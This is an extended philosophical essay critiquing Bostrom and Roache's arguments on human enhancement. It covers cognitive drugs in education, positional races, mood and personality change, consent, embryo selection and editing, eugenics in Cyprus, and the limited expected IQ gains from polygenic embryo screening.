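Bostrom and Roache argue that taking a cognition-enhancing drug for an exam is cheating if it breaks the rules, or if education is mainly a competition for grades and some students can't get the drug. But if education is meant to give students knowledge and skills, enhancement could serve that purpose.

Roache argues against a ban in more detail. Even if competition for qualifications matters, studying also enriches students, and a ban would deprive them of whatever the drugs added to that. A ban also wouldn't make the competition equal, because some students are naturally quicker or more disciplined, some have personal tutors, and some have to work in the evenings. Schools allow tutors and coffee, so opponents have to explain why modafinil (a narcolepsy drug) and Ritalin (a brand of methylphenidate, prescribed for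 attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, or ADHD) are different. Outside education, she thinks fairness often matters less than results. Nobody thinks less of Paul Erdős's theorems because he took amphetamines, and passengers would rather have an alert pilot than a fair contest between pilots.

The comparison with tutors is a parity argument. It shows that schools already tolerate a good deal of unfairness, but not that they should tolerate more. A school might accept tutoring because it can't realistically stop parents from paying for it, and still refuse to allow another advantage that money can buy. A student who secretly takes a forbidden drug is also cheating, even if the rule is bad, because the other students are following it.

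Roache accepts that schools should discourage a purely positional drug, but she sees a clear case for a ban only if the whole value of education lies in the competition for qualifications. She adds that the same argument would then justify abolishing the qualifications too. She also says philosophers are drawn to the topic of cheating because it is interesting, though safety, addictiveness and access are probably more important.

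### Enhancement that defeats itself

Bognar (2012), in *Enhancement and Equality*, shows why Roache's condition for a ban is too strict. His example is a gene therapy that makes children taller, and he ranks the outcomes as in the purely positional case above. He agrees that intelligence is not purely positional, but replies that pursuing a good can be self-defeating even if it has some absolute value. If the absolute benefit in the table were 2 instead of 5, both rivals would still enhance and both would end at −1. So a study drug could help every student learn more and still leave them all worse off because of its price and side effects, though whether a particular drug does so is an empirical question.

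Bognar also models inequality. Two people compete for a prize worth 1, which they split if neither enhances. If only one enhances, she takes all of it. If both do, they split the prize and also a social cost, c, so each gets (1 − c) ÷ 2. When c is between 0 and 1, both enhance and end up worse off than if neither had. When c is above 1, enhancing benefits only someone whose rival refrains. In a large population of such pairs, the share who enhance then settles at 1/c, which is half if c is 2 and a quarter if c is 4. Bognar expects the enhanced group to consist mostly of people who were already well off, because they are better able to bear the risk.

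The model assumes some of what it is supposed to prove. The two payoffs add up to 1 whether nobody enhances or one person does, so a lone enhancer gains only what the other person loses. But Bognar presents the enhancement as a health benefit, and one person doesn't become healthier at another's expense. If being enhanced were also worth 0.5 in itself, c would have to exceed 2, not 1, before the population divided. The unequal outcome would be less likely but still possible. Bognar in any case prefers widening access, for instance through public health systems once prices have fallen, to banning the enhancement.

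Sparrow (2015) worries about a different sort of race in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*. If enhancements improved as quickly as consumer electronics and people couldn't replace the ones they had, everyone would fall behind those born a few years later, even people who wanted only a better memory and never cared about competing. Sparrow estimates that people now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at the peak of their powers relative to others. In what he calls an "enhanced rat race", that might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, and a longer life would only mean more years of being out of date. He thinks people could reasonably want a ban on enhancements that can't be updated, even though each of them would choose one if it were available.

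Sparrow limits this argument to changes made in embryos and perhaps brain implants. It doesn't apply to most drugs, since people can usually switch to a better one. He also concedes that slow progress would be tolerable. That concession may matter more than he acknowledges, because it takes about twenty years to find out how a genetic change made in an embryo affects an adult's abilities. Genetic enhancements would therefore be hard to improve as quickly as mobile phones, and the improvement would be even harder to verify.

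### Silver's genetic elite

In *Remaking Eden* (1998), the geneticist Lee Silver feared a more permanent division. In his scenario, enhanced people pass their altered genes to their children, who add further improvements, until the enhanced become a separate species able to dominate everyone else. Bostrom and Roache accept that people with radically enhanced minds could gain a great deal of power, but they consider a two-tier society far-fetched for three reasons.

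Bostrom and Roache suggest that biomedical cognitive enhancement might narrow the differences between people. It tends to help most those who start from a low level, because correcting a specific deficit is usually easier than improving a brain that already works well. But their evidence comes from studies of modafinil, which don't settle whether inherited genetic changes would widen those differences. The drug's effects wear off within a day and are not passed on to children, whereas genetic changes could accumulate over generations. The studies give no reason to think that such changes would stop helping people who were already ahead.

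Bostrom and Roache also expect people to choose different enhancements, so that society would form a continuum instead of splitting into two groups. That is plausible if people choose independently of one another, but if their choices depend on what they can afford, the same families will buy most of the available enhancements, and their children will be able to afford the next ones. A continuum also wouldn't prevent large inequalities of power, since incomes form a continuum and the rich still have far more power than the poor.

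The third reason is that very different groups already live together, such as the tall and the short, the educated and the uneducated, and men and women. Men and women are an unfortunate example, because for most of recorded history men used their greater power to keep women out of universities, professions and parliaments. When unequal groups do live together on fair terms, it is usually because laws restrain the stronger one, and a cognitive elite might end up writing the laws. In a footnote, Bostrom and Roache set aside superhumanly intelligent machines, which they say raise special risks.

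### Do the weakest gain most?

Even for drugs, the evidence that weaker performers benefit most is thin. Randall, Shneerson and File (2005), whose study Bostrom and Roache cite, divided 89 healthy students by IQ and found that modafinil improved sustained attention in the lower group but not in the higher one. The lower group's average IQ was about 106, so both groups were above the population average. We can infer little from this about people near the low end of the bell curve, whom Bostrom and Roache most hope to help.

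The other study they cite, by Müller, Steffenhagen and colleagues (2004), compared 200 milligrams of modafinil with a placebo in 16 healthy volunteers. The drug reduced errors on the harder memory tasks, especially among the weaker performers. Sixteen people are very few to divide into stronger and weaker groups. Sorting people by test scores is also a problem in general, because anyone who scored badly through bad luck will probably do better next time, with or without a drug.

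Later work has made the drugs look less impressive. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies of people who were not sleep-deprived. Modafinil improved performance by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Methylphenidate improved it by 0.21, and dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. These averages don't show who gained most, but modafinil's is so small that the drug is unlikely to reduce inequality much.

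In *Not so smart?*, Bowman and colleagues (2023) tested all three drugs on a task closer to everyday problem-solving. They asked 40 adults to choose items of different weights and values to pack the most value into a knapsack with a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and made more moves than on a placebo, but packed less value. Participants who had been above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and the reverse happened to weaker participants. Differences in ability did shrink, but Bowman and colleagues attribute this to people searching more randomly, whereas Bostrom and Roache hoped for equality that came from helping weaker people.

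### Licensing drugs only for diseases

Bostrom and Roache partly blame the licensing system for the shortage of good enhancement drugs. Regulators approve medicines that prevent, detect or treat disease, so a company would struggle to get approval for a drug that simply helped healthy people think. Every drug then on the market that had some cognitive benefit for healthy people had begun as a treatment for a condition such as ADHD, narcolepsy or Alzheimer's disease.

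Bostrom and Roache argue that a system that officially excludes enhancement gives companies a reason to turn ordinary traits into disorders. People who would like to concentrate better must first be classified as ill, and the label may stigmatise them. Those who don't get a diagnosis need a sympathetic doctor or another source of enhancement. Well-connected and well-informed people are better at finding one, so the system ends up rationing enhancement by social advantage.

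Bostrom and Roache's main example is ADHD, which they estimate affects 3 to 5 per cent of American schoolchildren. In a 2022 national survey, 11.4 per cent of American children aged 3 to 17 had been diagnosed with it at some point, according to their parents. The two figures measure different things, and doctors have become better at recognising the condition, particularly in girls. One would expect this rise if Bostrom and Roache were right, but it does not prove that they are.

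Bostrom and Roache exaggerate when they write that the system has no room for enhancing medicine. Regulators have licensed contraceptive pills since 1960, and the FDA approved Botox for frown lines in 2002. But when the FDA approved a drug for growing longer eyelashes in 2008, the official indication was "hypotrichosis", or having too few eyelashes, which is the kind of relabelling that Bostrom and Roache complain about.

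Their remedy is to let companies develop enhancements openly, without first finding a disease for them to treat. This would at least produce trials in healthy people, and the Enhanced Games' appeal to FDA approval is no substitute for those. But it might not lead to many approvals. A patient who can't stay awake may accept headaches and insomnia as side effects of treatment, but a regulator would find it harder to justify them in a healthy student who could expect to move up five percentiles.

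## Changing mood, and choosing traits for others

Regulators approved Prozac to treat depression, but some patients wanted to go back on it after they had recovered. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer described these patients in *Listening to Prozac* (1993). They had felt "better than well" on the drug. Shy patients had become outgoing, compulsive ones had relaxed, and those with low self-esteem had gained confidence, although no doctor had counted these traits as part of the illness. Bostrom and Roache ask whether it would be wrong to prescribe the drug to someone who was not ill but wanted a change like this.

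The drug may not do for healthy people what it did for Kramer's patients, who had all been depressed. Dees writes in *Better Brains, Better Selves?* that it is still controversial whether such drugs significantly improve the mood of people who are not depressed. Still, according to Kahane in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, many people use antidepressants when it is doubtful that they have any disorder.

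### What counts as a better personality

A better memory retains more, or at least more of what matters, but it isn't obvious what makes a personality better. Someone so shy that ordinary conversation is distressing would probably be better off less shy, but it is hard to say whether a person who feels slightly uneasy at parties would improve by becoming the most outgoing person there. His friends might disagree with him about it. Bostrom and Roache point out that alcohol makes shy people bolder, yet sober people mostly prefer sober company. A happier mood also doesn't guarantee a better life, because people can learn about themselves and others from sadness and frustration.

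Bostrom and Roache leave open who should judge whether a change is an improvement. They think some changes plainly are, as when music lifts someone's spirits or a person lets go of an old grudge, and that a drug with the same effect would count as an enhancement. But in ordinary life these changes are responses to something. A man who forgives his brother has usually thought about what his brother did. If a pill removed his anger without any such thought, it is less clear that he has forgiven his brother.

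Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, makes a similar objection. He argues that people who overcome a fear by facing frightening things can see how their effort produced the result, whereas people who take a drug feel its effects without understanding them "in human terms", because it acts directly on the body. Bostrom and Roache reply that self-command is worth having even if it comes from a drug, and that we often pass up a more valuable way of getting something we want, as when we catch the bus instead of jogging or pay a gardener instead of digging ourselves.

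This is a good reply when the drug and the effort produce the same result, as the bus and the jog do. Kass can answer that they often don't. Someone who has learned to control her temper also knows what sets it off and what to do when it rises, and she can use that knowledge without tablets. But this shows only that the drug gives her less than practice would, and the drug may still greatly help someone who has practised for years without success.

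Authenticity can count for or against a drug. Some of Kramer's patients said Prozac had let them find their "true self", and came to see their earlier state as an alien condition that had lasted for years. But Bostrom and Roache also describe a woman who takes pills so that her feelings no longer respond to whatever happens to her and the people she loves. They think she has disabled an important part of her humanity. *Beyond Therapy*, by the President's Council on Bioethics, discusses the same worry in a section called "What Sorrow Teaches".

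Bostrom and Roache use a different test in each case. They trust Kramer's patients because they identify with the people they became. They criticise the woman because her feelings no longer fit events, though she might identify with her calm self just as sincerely. They don't say which test should take priority when the two conflict. A possible answer is that a drug threatens authenticity less if it leaves a person able to respond to what happens. For example, a widow who takes a drug to get through the funeral can still grieve, and a person made confident by a drug can still be embarrassed.

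### Enhancing people who cannot consent

In a 2003 television documentary, the biologist James Watson called real stupidity a disease and said he would like to get rid of it in the "lower ten percent". Bostrom and Roache find this abrasive but consider the practical problem of enhancing people with very low intelligence. These people may have the most to gain from cognitive enhancement, yet they are less likely to seek it out, and some cannot legally consent to it. Doctors may treat cancer or a broken leg in someone who cannot consent, because treatment is in that person's best interests. They could hardly justify a facelift on those grounds, and if only treating disease counts as serving a patient's best interests, they couldn't justify cognitive enhancement either.

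Bostrom and Roache avoid this result by adopting Julian Savulescu's view that what matters is well-being, whether or not a disease is reducing it. If a doctor may set a patient's leg for the sake of his well-being, the doctor may also enhance the patient's cognition for the same reason, without having to call him diseased, as long as the stress and risks don't outweigh the expected benefit. The treatment might enable the patient to decide for himself whether to keep his new abilities.

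Disability scholars would question how anyone knows that his well-being will rise. People with serious disabilities often rate their own lives much higher than outsiders do. A person with a severe intellectual disability may be unable to give a rating, so the estimate comes from doctors and carers, who value the abilities they have themselves. His lack of independence may also come partly from how others treat him. Some people who now have no say in where they live could choose if they had patient explanation and a trusted helper. In 2014 the UN committee on disability rights said that when an adult's wishes are unclear, others should follow the best interpretation of his will and preferences, not their own judgement of his best interests. By that standard, a man's pushing the tablet away every morning is a strong reason to stop giving it to him. Bostrom and Roache would treat his distress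 only as a harm to weigh against the benefits.

The promise that he could decide later is also less reassuring than it seems, because he would judge his old life with abilities, and perhaps values, that the treatment had given him. If he chose to go back, he would lose the capacity to make that choice for himself, and his carers would face the original question again.

These objections do not rule out a mild, reversible treatment that the person seems content to take, since parents and teachers already train children's minds without their consent. But drugs like modafinil have only small effects, so a mild treatment would not bring the independence that Bostrom and Roache hope for. A treatment strong enough to let a person run his own life would change much more of him, and the objections to it would be stronger.

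### Selecting an embryo and altering one

Future children can't consent to their parents' choices, but parents already affect their children's traits by choosing a partner or taking folic acid in pregnancy. Embryo selection goes further, and Savulescu thinks IVF patients who can use it have a duty to do so. His principle of procreative beneficence requires them to choose, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. If two embryos differ only in that one is disposed to high intelligence, he thinks they should implant that one.

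Some people object that the other embryo dies. Bostrom and Roache answer that IVF involves discarding embryos anyway, and that more than half of those conceived through sex fail to develop. The first point answers anyone who accepts ordinary IVF. The second is weaker, because an embryo's natural death is not a decision to discard it, and high infant mortality never made infanticide acceptable.

Choosing between embryos determines who will exist, whereas altering an embryo usually changes what a particular person will be like. If parents select an embryo that will grow into a blind child, they have not harmed her, provided her life is worth living, because she would not otherwise have existed. If they instead insert a gene for blindness into a healthy embryo, they take sight from someone who would have had it. Bostrom and Roache think this may be as wrong as blinding an infant.

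Bostrom and Roache don't apply the distinction consistently. In a footnote they suggest that the state might stop parents from compromising a child's interests by choosing a disability, citing Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a deaf couple who used a deaf friend's sperm to have a deaf baby. But with another donor the couple would have had a different child, so by the chapter's own reasoning they did not harm this one. The same problem arises when Bostrom and Roache recommend giving children good genes because it "will benefit our children". A child whose parents selected her for intelligence is no better off as a result, since she would not otherwise have existed. Savulescu's duty has to rest on the idea that a better life is a better outcome, whoever lives it.

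### Habermas and another person's intention

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic alteration even when it is safe. Parents normally shape their children through what he calls the "medium of reasons", so an adolescent can argue back and later reject what they taught her. But she can't argue with a decision her parents made about her genes before she was born. Habermas concludes that she is not the "undivided author" of her own life.

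Bostrom and Roache reply that pregnant women take folic acid and eat well without consulting the child. Early upbringing also shapes the nervous system permanently, and learning a first language is irreversible, yet a child must have one before she can give or consider reasons. They add that everyone's genes affect what they can achieve, whether or not anybody chose them, and that better health and intelligence would help a child carry out her own plans. As a last resort, she could destroy the enhancement by taking poison. No rational person would do so, and they take this as a sign that the enhancement isn't a burden.

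The reply about unchosen genes does not address Habermas's worry that another person chose the child's genes for a purpose. If a landslide blocks one person's road and a neighbour locks a gate across another's, both are equally blocked, but only the second has someone to blame. Similarly, a woman with an ordinary ear for music has nobody to blame for it, while one whose parents altered her genes to produce a violinist will know that they had a plan for her before she was born. Her ability to poison herself does not address this worry either.

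The examples of folic acid and language are better, because parents do act on purpose in both. Habermas can accept folic acid. He allows genetic treatment of grave disease on the assumption that the future child would agree to it, and no child would want the birth defects that folic acid helps prevent. Language is harder for him, since parents choose it for their own reasons and the child can't undo it. But she can use it to tell them they were wrong, and she could use a good memory for that too. So someone else's intention isn't enough to justify a complaint. It also matters how much of the child's life that person tried to decide, and the violinist's parents tried to decide a lot.

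Habermas's objection also applies less well to embryo selection, because a selected child cannot say that her parents changed her. Her parents may still expect her to develop the traits they paid for.

### Gifts, ambition and the Victorians

The political philosopher Michael Sandel is more concerned with the parents. He argues that to appreciate children as gifts is to "accept them as they come", and that the wish to design them doesn't fit with that kind of love. Bostrom and Roache object that he has no data showing that parents would love enhanced children less. They quote Bostrom's earlier remark that some might find it easier to love a child who is bright, beautiful, healthy and happy. They also note that good parents already encourage reading, arrange team sports and impose discipline.

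Bostrom has no data either, and his remark would worry many readers more than reassure them, because it implies that those parents would find a plain or sickly child harder to love. The parity argument is stronger, but Sandel answers that some ordinary parenting is already too controlling, so its resemblance to genetic design is a reason to do less of both. Similarly, Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, complains that screening companies such as Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. None of this shows that a parent who picks the healthier of two embryos loves the child any less.

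Bostrom and Roache do want to limit parents' choices to traits that help a child whatever she comes to value and whatever culture she lives in. A career in investment banking, for example, suits someone who wants the money and prestige and can stand the hours, but it would be bad to impose it on everyone. The philosopher Jonathan Glover recalls John Mackie saying that Victorians with genetic engineering might have designed their children to be "patriotic and pious". Bostrom and Roache name intelligence, health and happiness as suitable traits, and piety, competitiveness and sporting prowess as unsuitable.

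This rule is sensible and partly answers Habermas's objection, but parents have to apply it with the values they already hold. A devout Victorian would have said that piety was good for anyone, since everyone had a soul to save. Genetic scores add another problem, because researchers derive them from people in a particular time and place. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, imagines a score for educational achievement based on women in the sixteenth century, which would predict nothing about women today. Selecting for a trait that satisfies the rule may also select for others. A genetic tendency towards higher IQ is correlated with risks of anorexia and autism, according to the Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

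### Dignity

Francis Fukuyama worries that enhanced people could claim more rights than everyone else. Bostrom and Roache, who use "dignity" to mean the basis of a person's moral status, answer that this status doesn't vary with ability. Athletes and the well-educated have no more of it than the unfit and the uneducated, so enhanced people wouldn't either. Such a claim would therefore be unjustified, but enhanced people might still make it, since people with power have often persuaded themselves that they deserved more rights.

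Kass fears that trying to turn a man into more than a man might dehumanise him, as turning him into a cockroach would. He worries that the enhanced person might no longer live in a fitting human way. Even if that person had equal moral status, this worry would remain, because a person can have full rights and still live badly.

### Eugenics and the Cyprus programme

Bostrom and Roache say the state eugenics programmes of the twentieth century were wrong because they killed people or stopped them from having children. They argue that eugenics need not be coercive and cite Cyprus, which had run a programme for over twenty years against thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder whose severe form is fatal without treatment. About one Cypriot in seven carries the gene, and a child of two carriers has a one in four chance of having the disorder. Bostrom and Roache call the programme non-coercive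 because couples who took the test were free to have children and could choose a state-funded abortion.

Beck (2016), in *The Loving Care of Postcolonial Subjects*, gives a less comfortable account, based on interviews with Cypriot doctors. From 1983 the Church of Cyprus required a certificate of testing before it would bless an engagement or perform a wedding. Cypriots had no civil marriage then, so anyone who wanted to marry had to take the test. Counsellors told couples who were both carriers to avoid having children or, in later years, to use IVF with embryo testing. Younger doctors told Beck that Minas Hadjiminas, who founded the programme, had once sent a policeman to remind a family of a missed prenatal appointment.

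The laboratory did not tell the Church the results, and couples still decided for themselves whether to marry and have children. Beck reports no public resistance, and most couples had seen the disease among relatives or neighbours. Births of affected children fell almost to zero, which freed money for much better care of existing patients. The chapter is right that carriers could reproduce, but wrong to call the programme non-coercive without qualification, because the test was compulsory in practice and the advice was not neutral. People may reasonably think that a fatal disease justified this pressure, but that would not make the programme non-coercive.

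The programme's reliance on weddings has since become a weakness. In the Cyprus Mail's *Thalassaemia prevention methods need modernising* (2023), Androulla Eleftheriou of the Thalassaemia International Federation asked the authorities to provide certificates to couples who have children outside church marriage.

### How much embryo selection can do

Bostrom and Roache predicted that selecting embryos for traits such as intelligence would have weak effects, because couples have few embryos and many genes influence each trait. They expected stronger effects from choosing egg or sperm donors, although an American sperm bank that tried to recruit Nobel laureates struggled to find any who were willing and closed in 1999.

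Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested the idea with a mathematical model and simulated embryos. A polygenic score adds up many genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait. The average gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo instead of an average one is roughly

gain ≈ 0.77 × σ × r × √(ln n)

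where σ is the standard deviation of the trait (15 points for IQ), r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and n is the number of embryos. Because of the square root and the logarithm, extra embryos soon stop helping much. A thousand embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. A better score helps more, since doubling r doubles the gain.

The 2019 score explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ, which makes r about 0.21. In the simulations, the gain was about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the usual number from one IVF cycle. The formula slightly overestimates the gain when there are few embryos. Individual results would vary widely. Karavani and colleagues also considered a more favourable case, in which the score explained 15 per cent of the variation. The top-scoring embryo of ten would then have an expected IQ of about 106, but still a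 one in four chance of an IQ below 100. For height, they had real data from 28 families with an average of nearly ten grown children each. The Carmi Lab reports that the top-scoring child was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, compared with about a tenth for a random guess.

Companies now say they can do better. Nucleus Genomics announced its embryo service in June 2025 at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. By December it was running New York subway advertisements for an $8,999 service covering up to 20 embryos, according to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* (2025). Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, rejected the comparison with eugenics and said that "best" meant reducing disease risk, although the app also showed height, eye colour and intelligence. By 2026 the company was offering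 to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict such traits, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Herasight, Orchid and Genomic Prediction also sell embryo scores, and Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says the technology is ready for use.

In September 2026 Nucleus published a figure of 14.3 IQ points for ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores. The projected gain over an average embryo is about half that.

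| | Variation in IQ explained | Gain with 5 embryos | Gain with 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | about 2.5 points | about 3 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | about 5.4 points | about 7.2 points |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the score. Going from 4.3 to 19 per cent roughly doubles r, so the gain should roughly double too. If the 19 per cent figure is accurate, the gain of 7 points is almost half a standard deviation, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, and too large to call "weak". But Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry, and scores predict less well for other groups. Nobody has yet followed children born after this kind of selection into adulthood.

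Tests on siblings are essential because scores usually predict better among strangers. Emily Merchant says in UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15 per cent of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings. Parents choosing between embryos are choosing between siblings, so the lower figure applies, which cuts the expected gain by about two-fifths.

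The Infinitesimal's blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that selecting among ten embryos gains about 6 IQ points, and notes that a person's scores on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. This comparison makes the gain sound smaller than it is, because retest differences go both up and down and cancel out over many tests, while an average gain would remain.

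Porneso reports that in December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said the evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic screening. The society also placed selection for non-medical traits outside the scope of reproductive medicine, which amounts to drawing the line between therapy and enhancement that Bostrom and Roache reject. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog, ruled that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its embryo screening for IQ, height, eye colour and disease risk. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

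Savulescu's duty applies when other things are equal, but for IVF patients they often aren't. Many are infertile and have few embryos, and with two embryos the expected gain would be under 3 points even on Nucleus's figures. Clinics normally choose the embryo that looks most likely to result in a birth. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, compared that method with choosing by genetic risk. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and the effect of that difference on a child's later health is unknown. A couple who passed over the more viable embryo for such a small gain might end up with no child.
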